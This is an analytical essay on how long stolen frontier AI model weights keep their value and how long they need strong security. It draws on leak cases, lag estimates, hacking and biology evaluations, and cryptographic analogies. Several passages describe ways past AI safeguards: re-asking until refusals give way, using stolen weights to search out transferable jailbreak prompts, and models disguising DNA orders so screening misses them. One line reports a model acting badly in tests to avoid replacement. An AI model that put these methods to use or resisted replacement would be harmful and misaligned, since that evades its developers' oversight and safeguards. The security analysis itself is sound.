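| 6 | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 4.6 months | $17 million |
| 16 | Scher, median | 3.0 months | $6.3 million |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 2.0 months | $1.7 million |

The last column assumes that the price of computing stays the same. If chips also get cheaper, the dollar cost falls faster.

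Comparing individual models doesn't settle which rate is right. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4. DeepSeek used about a sixth as many for its V3 model of December 2024, which scored higher. Those two models suggest that the computing needed fell almost threefold a year. But DeepSeek's updated R1 model of May 2025 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with about an eighth of the estimated computing. At that pace, the computing needed would fall several thousandfold in a year, which is absurd. DeepSeek was probably already more efficient than Anthropic in February, or Anthropic had spent some of its computing on abilities that the index doesn't capture.

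For recent models, r is probably above 3, because the older estimate leaves out so much of modern training. The evidence for rates as high as 60 is much weaker. Those rates also describe catching up with an existing model, which is easier than building the first one because a latecomer knows it can be done and can often learn from the leader's outputs. Catch-up rates are still the right kind for judging a theft, because a thief who didn't steal the weights would have to catch up.

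The table probably also understates what it would cost a thief to train an equivalent model instead of stealing one, because it counts only the computing for one successful training run and leaves out failed experiments and salaries. A company with experienced researchers might reproduce last year's $100 million model for $17 million, but a criminal group with the same budget and no such researchers couldn't. The weights may therefore stay worth stealing for that group long after others can reproduce the model cheaply.

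The price of using a model can fall even faster. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Those prices include any profit the companies make and don't show what either model cost to train.

### Two sets of weights that got out

Leaks give a rough check on these numbers. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, and Meta had spent about a million chip-hours training it. At $2 per chip-hour, a copy saved its holder roughly $2 million in training costs.

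In Meta's own tests, the largest LLaMA model was about as good as PaLM, a much larger Google model. LLaMA was therefore near the frontier when it leaked, but less than two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far better. The weights stayed attractive for longer because hobbyists had no free model as good and soon learned to run the smaller versions on laptops. On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, a better family of models that anyone could download and most companies could use commercially. Until then, for about four and a half months, the leaked files had given people something they couldn't otherwise get.

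Llama 2's weights are worth almost nothing today. In Epoch AI's table, the largest Llama 2 model scores 113. Google's Gemma 2 9B, released in June 2024 with only 9 billion weights, scores about 120, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores about 152.

The other case involved the French developer Mistral. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a compressed model, miqu-1-70b, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, then Mistral's best model, which was available only as an online service. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2.

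That leak was briefly valuable because few free models, if any, were as good. In April, less than three months later, Mistral published Mixtral 8x22B under a licence that lets anyone use it. Mistral reported that the new model scored 77.8% on a common test of general knowledge, compared with the 75.3% it had earlier reported for Mistral Medium. The company has since given away far stronger models. It published the weights of Large 4 in the same week of November 2026 as Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

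Two cases are weak evidence, and both probably make the useful life of stolen weights look shorter than it usually would be. Meta and Mistral already published models, and soon released better ones than those that had leaked. The best model from OpenAI or Anthropic, if stolen, would keep its value until another company matched it.

### What the lag figures leave out

Tests capture only part of what makes a model useful. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they have a point that every test belongs to a particular era. Once most models score near the top, a test can't show which of them is better, so old tests make the gap look smaller than it is.

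Lag figures also count from a model's release, but a thief can steal the model earlier, so the figures can understate how long stolen weights stay ahead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Anyone who stole the weights right after training would have had them for about seven months before the release. Epoch AI adds that the leading companies don't always release their most capable models. Outsiders may not know that a private model exists for them to match.

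The open-weight lag depends above all on developers continuing to publish strong models, and several have become less willing to do so. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but kept their successor, Muse Spark, closed. The analysis firm RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has grown, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* in the Japanese outlet @IT. Alibaba, one of the main Chinese publishers of open weights, offers its large Qwen 4 model only as an online service, according to Tom's Hardware.

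Other companies have moved the opposite way. Amazon, for example, published Ergo in December 2026. But only a handful of companies can train a near-frontier model and are willing to give it away. If they all stopped releasing models, training an equal model would keep getting cheaper, but thieves who couldn't train one would no longer have a free substitute to wait for.

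## Which kinds of value fade and which remain

Because models overtake each other so quickly, it is tempting to conclude that stolen weights are hardly worth worrying about. The argument goes like this:

1. Other models soon overtake a stolen frontier model.
2. A stolen model is valuable because it is ahead of other models.
3. So a stolen model soon loses its value.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. There is good evidence that other models soon overtake each leader, and an equal open-weight model usually arrives within four to eight months. But the other premise, that a stolen model is valuable because it is ahead, accounts only for relative value, not absolute value. A model can fall from first place to twentieth without getting any worse at writing software that breaks into a hospital's computers.

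### The exchange between Rodriguez and Nevo

In his 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris, RAND's Sella Nevo took this argument seriously only for competition between countries, and even there he thought a theft might bring "years of advantage". That estimate now looks too high, because a country that can download a model four to eight months behind the frontier gains only about four to eight months by stealing the best one, unless it also uses the stolen model to speed up its own AI research.

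Nevo rejected the argument as it applied to misuse, because a dangerous model stays dangerous after a better one appears. He was most worried about biology, because he thought no other technology could currently kill as many people. He also had reason to expect that somebody would try. Within a month of GPT-4's launch, someone used it to build a program called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, though the program didn't get very far.

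Nevo's answer is right for Rodriguez's question, which was about the next generation of frontier models. Most of those are closed, so using one instead of the stolen model would expose the thief to monitoring. In 2026, for example, Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned their accounts. Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. But nobody monitors the users of a downloaded model, and Rodriguez and Nevo didn't discuss what happens when an equally capable open-weight model comes out.

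### Total danger and the danger added by theft

Once an equally capable open-weight model has been released, a stolen model that could help with a biological attack is as dangerous as before, but the theft no longer makes an attack more likely.

The total danger is the chance of an attack by anyone who has the ability, however they got it. The danger added by theft is the part of that chance that would disappear if the theft had never happened:

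added danger = chance of an attack with the theft − chance without it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack is 1% a year if nobody steals the model and 3% a year if somebody does. The theft adds two percentage points. Then someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, and the chance rises to 6% a year whether or not the first model was stolen. The theft now adds nothing to the risk, even though the risk is higher. The company can reasonably stop paying to guard the weights, but a government worried about biological attacks has more to do.

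The added risk in the months before the open release still matters. Raising the annual chance of the attack by two percentage points for six months adds about one percentage point in total. If the attack would kill a million people, that is about 10,000 expected deaths.

During those months a theft may also be worse than an open release would have been, because the thief has the model's abilities and most defenders don't. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that open-weight models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. For example, CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on some closed models had mistaken the work for an attack.

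Developers of open-weight models use the same subtraction to decide whether a release is safe and call the result marginal risk. Meta tested its Code World Model on chemistry and biology and found it did no better than comparable open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that publishing the weights was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe. The American company Reflection AI reached a similar conclusion about Beam, its first open-weight model.

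This method is not enough on its own. If each developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release adds much, but the total danger can still become very large. The subtraction also gives the wrong result if the open model is equal on general tests but worse at the dangerous task.

### Hacking ability in open-weight models

Dangerous abilities can reach open-weight models later than general ability does. Kimi K3's weak results in the joint British and American hacking test are the clearest example. A thief who stole one of the leading closed models in July 2026 would have got hacking ability that Kimi K3 couldn't provide.

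Once an open-weight model has a hacking ability, very little stops people from using it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of the offensive work in that test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. A full-length attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $1.19 at advertised prices.

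### Biological ability in open-weight models

Open-weight models already do very well on written biology tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models on tests from SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological attacks.

| Test | Subject | Expert biologists | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | Under 33% | 59% (Kimi K3) |
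| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | Under 14% | 48% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory virology | 21% | 56% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | Under 31% | 61% (Beam) |

The experts' scores look low partly because most of these tests give credit for a question only if a person or model selects every correct statement and no wrong ones. Even so, the weakest of the 13 models scored 48% on the pathogen test, well above the experts.

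Knowing the answers is not nearly enough to make a weapon, so Reflection also ran a small trial with people. It recruited 20 participants with no scientific education and gave ten of them Beam and the other ten Kimi K3. Each had five hours to plan how a laboratory could recreate the 1918 influenza virus, with no other help. A specialist then graded the plans against 14 things a workable plan would need.

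Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi K3 users 6.6, but most of that difference came from one Kimi K3 user who scored 56. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

The trial only weakly supports that conclusion, though it is plausible. The trial had no comparison group working without an AI model, nobody tested any of the plans in a laboratory, and 20 people are too few to estimate how often someone would match the person who scored 56. It also can't show how much the models would help a trained biologist.

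It is harder to say what a thief would gain by stealing a closed model instead of downloading one of these. Reflection compared Beam only with other open models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said her team tested several open-weight models and found their abilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and their safeguards easy and cheap to remove. But in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she describes getting information from a model as one small step, because an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she also said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

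If Guerra's team is right, stealing a closed model currently adds less to the danger in biology than in hacking. But the evidence is thin. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four practices for testing open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family's developers had followed all four practices, and most had followed none.

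### Abilities that might never reach open models

Some dangerous abilities might never reach open-weight models, because developers can try to keep them out. For example, they can filter the training data so that a model never learns how to make a virus more infectious. Removing the model's refusals would then achieve little, because a user would still have to find the missing material and supply it. Hacking ability is harder to keep out, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix.

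Developers don't yet seem to do this consistently. Reflection removed personal data and "not safe for work" content from Beam's training data, but said filters for specific harms would come later. Beam then scored highest of the 13 models on the pathogen test.

Developers could also stop publishing their most capable models, or governments could make them stop. China matters most here because its companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. In July 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported warnings from policy analysts that Chinese regulation might soon change.

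These measures would make open-weight models safer but keep stolen weights dangerous for longer. If no open-weight model ever learned to help with a biological weapon, a stolen closed model that could do so would keep adding danger for years. The owner of such a model would have to guard it for much longer than the general open-weight lag suggests, perhaps until society had better defences.

### Adaptation buffers

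The danger can also fade because defences improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" to mean reducing the expected harm from an AI ability that has already spread to a given extent. If every hospital fixes the flaws that a stolen model can exploit, the thief still has the model but can do less with it. The release of an equally capable open-weight model removes only the danger added by the theft, whereas adaptation also reduces the total danger.

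In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and models that anyone can get an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people can see what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Toner was arguing against a proposal to stop the spread of dangerous AI in roughly the way governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. She thinks this could work for what she calls frontier targets, where the aim is to control or track the most advanced models, because building those takes enormous numbers of chips. It works badly for a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling.

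She asks readers to imagine that nuclear technology had developed like this, with a bomb needing less uranium and less enrichment every year. At first, governments could control the material by watching mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In reality, a simple bomb still requires tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which is why guarding the material still works 80 years later.

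Toner doesn't think the spread of a fixed ability can be prevented forever, but she supports delaying it to give defenders more time. Preventing theft is one way to delay it. A thief who steals a model on the day its developer finishes it gets the dangerous ability at the start of this buffer, when hardly anyone has prepared.

She does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. Her argument covers only people misusing AI, and she is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

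### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic deliberately created an adaptation buffer when it announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The general-purpose model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Anthropic said the software industry needed time to prepare, and that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

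Anthropic gave model access to a small group of partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI driven cyberattacks*). They were meant to find and fix the flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

They found flaws quickly. By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand that they or the model rated as serious, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

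Fixing them took longer. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real, and 62% were real and as serious as the model had estimated.

Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. These figures come from the company that makes the model, and they probably make the maintainers look a little slower than they were, since many reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. Companies repairing their own code went faster, using another Anthropic model, Claude Opus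 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

If somebody had stolen Mythos Preview in April, each software flaw fixed afterward would have left the thief with one less to attack. But six weeks later, most of the serious flaws reported in open-source software had apparently not been fixed. A fix also protects only the people who install it, and many take months to do so. The hacking value of a stolen model therefore fades gradually and unevenly, with well-run companies becoming safe first.

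Stolen weights may never lose all their value for attacking software, because programmers keep writing new flaws. Developers can find and fix many of these by scanning new code with an equally good model before they release it. The thief would then have to find a flaw the scan missed, which is possible but much harder than attacking unchecked code.

### Why biological defences take longer

Software is easier to defend than people mainly because it is easy to copy. Once a programmer has written a fix, the company can send it to millions of computers within hours. With a vaccine, somebody still has to manufacture, transport and inject every dose after scientists have developed and tested it.

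Defenders can also use the attacker's tool to find what needs fixing, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. A model might help scientists design a vaccine, but they still have to test it on living things, and they may not know which disease to prepare for. Regulators also demand much more evidence for a vaccine than for a software fix, because a company can withdraw a fix the same day if it breaks a program, while doctors can't remove a vaccine from someone's body.

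Toner suggests preparations that would help against many diseases, such as a universal flu vaccine, stockpiles of protective equipment and better systems for spotting outbreaks. She says she isn't a biosecurity expert and means these only as a sketch, but they give an idea of how much work preparing would take. Scientists have worked on a universal flu vaccine for many years, for example, without producing a usable one.

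Screening orders for DNA may be the closest thing to a software patch. Most people who want a particular DNA sequence buy it from a specialist company, which can check whether the sequence comes from a dangerous virus. RAND recommends screening as one of four layers of defence, along with limiting access to dangerous information, detecting misuse early, and being able to respond quickly to an attack and trace who did it.

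Screening will need updating as models improve. Reflection tested whether open-weight models could disguise dangerous sequences so that screening software wouldn't recognise them. The best model, Kimi K3, averaged 46%. Other AI models graded the attempts and nobody placed a real order, so suppliers might have caught more of them.

Some software is slow to fix too. Power stations and factories often run on old equipment that their owners rarely update, and Toner worries that improving security there may prove extremely difficult. Still, defences against biological attacks are slower, so a model's ability to help with one keeps its absolute value for longer and is more like fissile material in that respect. This doesn't mean that a biological attack is more likely this year, and a biological attacker also faces practical obstacles that a hacker doesn't.

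### Four uses of a stolen model

A thief who wants to sell a rival service depends almost entirely on relative value, because customers can choose between models. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that the business would be unprofitable even at the start. A large company can run the same model more cheaply than a thief can, and the owner of a stolen unreleased model could release it and win the customers. Another government might pay over $100 million for the file, but Banerjee doubts it would be worth much if free models were only a couple of months behind. The owner could also train its models to respond in an unusual way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the rival service to prove the theft. Banerjee wrote this quickly and gives no sales data, but the reasoning seems sound. The argument that a stolen model soon loses its value is correct for a thief who wants to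 sell access to it.

Breaking into computers depends on absolute value, which falls as defenders fix flaws. The danger added by theft also ends once an open-weight model is as good at hacking as the stolen one. But a thief who gets into a network before then may be able to stay. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and didn't involve a stolen AI model, hackers suspected of working for Russian intelligence put back doors (hidden ways in) into a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. They used these to get into more than 200 of the organisations and had about 14 months of undetected access, Nevo told Rodriguez. A thief could use a few months with the best hacking model to plant back doors too. Fixing the original flaw wouldn't remove a back door that nobody had found.

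A model's usefulness for making a biological weapon also depends on its absolute value, and defences improve slowly, so the total danger may last for many years. How much a theft adds to it depends on which open-weight models the thief could download instead. At the end of 2026, those may be nearly as useful as the stolen model, particularly to a novice, who would probably have more trouble with the laboratory work than with finding information. A trained team might gain more from a better model. If a closed model made as big a jump in biology as Mythos Preview made in hacking, stealing it would add much more danger until an open-weight model caught up or developers found a way to prevent that danger.

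A thief can also study the stolen weights to prepare attacks on the owner's later models. The weights let the thief calculate how small changes to a prompt affect the chance of a harmful answer, and use this to search for prompts that defeat the model's safety training. Researchers have done this with open-weight models and found that some of the prompts also worked on closed ones. Such prompts are more likely to work on a later model if the owner trained it in much the same way as the stolen one.

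The stolen model doesn't have to be more advanced than others for this use, and an equally capable open-weight model from another company is a poor substitute, because the thief wants to know about this owner's models. The file becomes less useful for this purpose as the owner changes its designs and training methods, which may take longer than open-weight models take to catch up. The file doesn't contain the separate filters that many companies use to check prompts and answers, and Banerjee thinks it would reveal the model's architecture but little about how the owner trained it. An owner who doesn't know about the theft may keep repeating the same weaknesses in later models, but one who discovers it can look for them and train later models to resist them.

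## How long a set of weights needs strong protection

A stolen model loses its value faster for some uses than for others, and its owner can't choose how a thief will use it. The owner therefore has to guard the weights until they are no longer worth stealing for any seriously harmful use. That time, the protection period, can be much longer than the time the model stays ahead of its competitors.

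### A rule for when protection can end

For any harmful use, a theft stops adding danger once an equally good open-weight model is available or defences have caught up. Let A be the number of months from the end of training until the open-weight model appears, and D the number until defences catch up. The company can relax once at least one of these has happened for every use:

protection period = the largest min(A, D) across all harmful uses

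where min(A, D) means the smaller of A and D.

The table below covers a hypothetical model that a company releases on the day it finishes training. The waits of four months for general use and seven for hacking are close to measured open-weight lags. The 24 months for biology is an assumption, because nobody has measured that lag in the same way. The figures for defences are invented.

| Use of the stolen model | Equal open-weight model (A) | Defences catch up (D) | Protection can end |
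|---|---|---|---|
| General use, such as competing with the owner | 4 months | Never | 4 months |
| Hacking | 7 months | 18 months | 7 months |
| Biological weapons | 24 months | 120 months | 24 months |

The company has to guard this model for 24 months, six times as long as the general lag suggests. The slowest use decides the answer, so the assumed figure for biology matters more than the two measured ones:

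| Wait for an equal open-weight model in biology | Protection period | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months | Hacking |
| 12 months | 12 months | Biology |
| 24 months | 24 months | Biology |
| 60 months | 60 months | Biology |
| Never | 120 months | Defences against biological attacks |

Because the lag in biology is 24 months, the protection period would stay the same even if open-weight developers cut the general lag from four months to zero. Studies of the general lag, even accurate ones, are therefore a poor guide to when a company can stop guarding its weights.

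Today's models may belong in the first row, since Guerra's team at RAND found that open-weight models were about as capable in biology as closed ones. A closed model that made a large jump in biology would belong further down. An unspecified future model could need strong protection for anywhere from several months to many years.

The measured lags start at a model's release, so a company that delays the release has to add the delay to every wait for an open-weight model. A seven-month delay, like OpenAI's with GPT-4, would make the waits in the first table 11, 14 and 31 months.

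### Early protection matters most

An earlier theft does more harm. Somebody who steals the example model on the first day has 24 months before an equally good model for biology is free, whereas somebody who steals it in month 20 has four. If a theft is equally likely in any month, a thief in the first year gets 18 months of exclusive use on average, and a thief in the second year gets six. Guarding the file in the first year therefore prevents three quarters of the exclusive use that guarding it for both years would prevent, assuming the guards are equally effective throughout.

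A company might also lower the security level before the period ends. In the example, biology is the only use left after seven months. RAND places well-resourced terrorist groups among the attackers that level 3 should stop, so level 3 might be enough for the remaining 17 months if those groups are the main worry. This is a bit risky, because a state could also want the model for biology, or could steal it and pass it on.

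But weights that need protection only briefly can still need strong protection during that time. In the 2024 essay Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. A country with such a model could use it to build a better one, then use that one to build the next. Even a few months of this might decide who leads in AI, so the owner might need level 5 protection for a model that will be obsolete by the end of the year.

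### Codes and secrets with an end date

Cryptographers have long designed protection to last for a limited time. They call the time a message must stay secret its cover time, and a cipher is good enough if breaking it takes longer than that.

In 1998, for example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, built a machine to attack DES, a cipher that was then a US government standard. DES has 2⁵⁶ possible keys and the machine could test about 90 billion a second, so trying them all would take about nine days. If an army had used DES to encrypt plans for an attack 12 hours later, the machine would have had about a 5% chance of finding the key before the attack. Patients' records have to stay secret for much longer than nine days, so a hospital that protected them with DES would almost certainly have had them exposed.

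The army chose the time of the attack, so it knows when its message will stop mattering. An AI company can only estimate the cover time of its weights, because it doesn't know when somebody else will release an equally good model.

The mathematician Michele Mosca added the time that defenders need to prepare. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, will break some of the encryption that people use today, and a spy can copy encrypted files now and wait. Let x be how long the data must stay secret, y how long the owner needs to switch to new encryption, and z how long until such a computer exists. The owner has a problem if

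x + y > z

because the owner will still be using the old encryption y years from now, and whatever it encrypts then has to stay secret for another x years.

Suppose a quantum computer that can break current encryption is 15 years away, and switching to quantum-resistant encryption takes five years. Hospital records that must stay secret for 50 years would be at risk, since 50 + 5 is far more than 15. Weights that need protection for only two years would be safe, because 2 + 5 is well under 15. A thief who copied the encrypted weights and waited 15 years to decrypt them would get a model that had lost its value years earlier.

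Governments put end dates on secrets too. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information required American officials to set a date or event for declassification when they first classified something. If they couldn't decide, the default was ten years. Most records became public automatically after 25 years unless an agency had grounds for an exemption, such as that the information would help somebody make or use weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear weapon designs come under a separate law that sets no expiry date.

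A specific event is a better end point for strong protection of model weights than a fixed date. When training ends, a company could decide to keep the model at level 4 until an open-weight model matches it on private tests of hacking and biology, with both models' refusals removed. If open-weight developers were slower than expected, the protection would last longer.

### Security levels with a time limit

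RAND's security levels have no time limit, but Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) adds one. The forecast accompanies AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario of how AI might develop through 2027. Dean keeps RAND's five categories of attacker and defines each security level for weights as a 95% chance of resisting attackers in the matching category who try to steal a frontier model's weights "in under 2 months".

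Two months is slightly longer than the seven weeks for which the median frontier model has held the lead. It is much shorter than the 24 months in the example, so it matters how the odds build up. Suppose that a new attempt starts every two months and that each has a 5% chance of success. The chance that a file survives for n months is then

0.95^(n/2)

| How long the file needs protection | Chance that nobody steals it |
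|---|---|
| 4 months | 90% |
| 7 months | 84% |
| 24 months | 54% |
| 120 months | 5% |

A system with a 95% chance of resisting each two-month attempt has only about a 54% chance of lasting 24 months. To have a 95% chance of lasting that long, it would need about a 99.6% chance of resisting each attempt.

The calculation is only a rough guide because real attempts aren't independent. A system that has survived ten of them is probably better than the 95% suggests, while a thief who fails may learn enough to succeed the next time. RAND notes that its estimates of what attackers can do describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success is higher if there are many. It says the leading state hacking groups can run more than 100 standard operations a year, though not all against AI companies.

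How long a model needs protection also determines how slow a leak the company must be able to detect. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so a thief who copies them over a network needs either a fast connection or a lot of time. To steal a two-terabyte file in two months, the thief has to move about 390 kilobytes a second without anyone noticing. Over 24 months, 32 kilobytes a second would be enough, so a company that guards the model for that long has to detect a leak at about a twelfth of the rate.

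RAND's measures for level 4 include hardware-enforced limits on output. Some of the experts it interviewed thought these limits would be very useful and hardly affect customers, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt the company's service. The limits do not stop an employee from leaving with the weights on a disk.

Dean's definition is awkward for the strongest attackers because he keeps RAND's description of top-priority state operations, which take several years, but measures security over less than two months. The two time spans are compatible if a state starts early. It could recruit an employee or tamper with equipment long before training finishes, then copy the file as soon as it exists. The two months would cover only the last part of the operation, so a company that strengthened its security on the day training ended might be too late.

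### One file and the whole site

The main objection to relaxing security is that a leading AI company always has a newest model to protect. Each set of weights may need strong protection only briefly, but the buildings and networks that hold the weights need it for as long as the company keeps making dangerous models.

If a company finishes a new model every g months and each needs protection for P months, it has about P/g models to protect at any time. With a new model every four months and a protection period of 24 months, it has six. If the period were cut to four months, the company would always have one model to protect, unless it started finishing models less often.

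The odds in the last row of the table also apply to the site. If it has a 95% chance of preventing theft in each two-month period, it has only about a 5% chance of getting through ten years without losing a model, even if each model needs protection for just a few months. A thief doesn't need a particular model if another valuable one will be there soon.

Some attackers could steal newer models without breaking in again. RAND notes that skilled attackers usually stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. A spy with that kind of access could take a company's current model, then the next two or three as the company finished them. Each model might be useful only briefly, but together they would keep the spy's employer close to the frontier for as long as the access lasted.

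A plutonium store also needs permanent guards, because its plutonium will still be worth stealing in 50 years, even if the government stops making more. An AI company needs them because it keeps training new frontier models. If it stopped, the protection period for its last dangerous weights would end, perhaps within a few years, and the site could return to ordinary security.

So the objection is a good argument against relaxing security at a leading company's main sites, but it doesn't show that every old model needs the same protection as the newest one.

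### Security takes longer to build than a lead lasts

A company can't wait until it has a dangerous model to start building the security for it. By a simpler form of Mosca's reasoning, the company will be late if y, the time needed to build the security, is greater than z, the time until it finishes the first model that needs it. How long the model needs protection doesn't affect this, because the weights are worth most to a thief when the model is new.

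Estimates of y vary, but all are long compared with a typical lead. Aschenbrenner thought in Situational Awareness that securing weights against states probably needed "many years of lead times", because it requires new hardware, new data centre designs, and repeated testing and improvement. Dean was more optimistic. In his scenario, the US and Chinese governments each take about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5, but only by making it a top priority at a time when AI systems are better than people at cybersecurity. Professionals he polled at AI security workshops leaned towards thinking that level 5 would take more than six months with top-priority government help.

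Even 12 months is about seven times as long as the median frontier model has stayed in the lead. A company that started at level 3 on the day it finished a dangerous model would probably finish several more before it reached level 5.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner didn't think companies needed all of this security yet. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for the Chinese government, and that strong protection would matter a few years later, when AI systems could do most of what people do. He still wanted companies to start immediately because the security would take time to build. RAND gives similar but less urgent advice. It generally recommends finishing one security level before working on the next, but says a company that needs to climb several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures early.

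Starting early on security slows down research sooner. Aschenbrenner accepted that a company might lose ground if it worked 10% more slowly than its rivals. But he thought the country would be better off keeping 90% of the progress than letting another country steal all of it, and that a gradual start would disrupt research less than a sudden crackdown later. His argument is weaker if the thieves would succeed anyway. He cited a security expert who thought that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority. In that case, the early work would stop China only if a government joined in, though it would still help against criminals and less determined states.

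### Retired models

Companies can relax security most easily for models they no longer use. A company usually retires a model because a newer one is better or cheaper to run, but the old weights may still need years of strong protection if the model was unusually good at something dangerous. They may also help a thief prepare attacks on the company's newer models.

But strong protection is easier once a model is retired, because the company gives up very little by locking away weights that hardly anyone needs. A model that serves customers has to be connected to the internet somehow, which RAND describes as one of the main difficulties in isolating it. Once customers stop using the model, the company can encrypt the weights and keep them on a machine with no network connection, as RAND recommends at level 5 for weights that aren't in production use.

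Deleting every copy of a model's weights would end the need to protect them, much as using up plutonium in a reactor does. But in November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released, and every later model that it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to keep old models available for research and possibly for users who miss them. It also mentioned the models' own possible interests, and tests in which a model facing replacement had behaved badly to avoid being replaced.

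This commitment requires strong security only until a model's protection period ends. If Anthropic keeps a model for 20 years and its protection period is two, the company could store it like any other valuable business file for the remaining 18. Anthropic has to guard each preserved model until its period ends, and the number of files grows with every release. It also has to arrange what happens to the files if the company closes before its newest models' protection periods end.

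After the protection period, a company could let more employees use the old weights, rent cheaper data centres for them or allow customers to run them on their own machines. It could also remove some layers of security. RAND asks for two independent layers at security level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, but a model that anyone could match with a free download wouldn't need eight.

Before a company weakens the protection on an old model, it should move that model away from the new ones. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the common ways to get around a security system, and a thief who breaks into a weakly guarded server may be able to use it to reach a better guarded one. Moving the old files also takes work, so a small company may find it simpler to protect everything equally.

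None of the leading developers appears to have published a policy that lowers a model's security because of its age. Their safety policies generally tie security to what a model can do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework came closest. It let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirmed that the risk had changed and announced the adjustment publicly. Tying the adjustment to an event makes more sense than tying it to age, because a two-year-old model that is still the best at something dangerous needs more protection than a month-old model that is no better than a freely available one.

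### The withdrawn US export rule

The US government once wrote part of this reasoning into law. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May, but the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would formally withdraw and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

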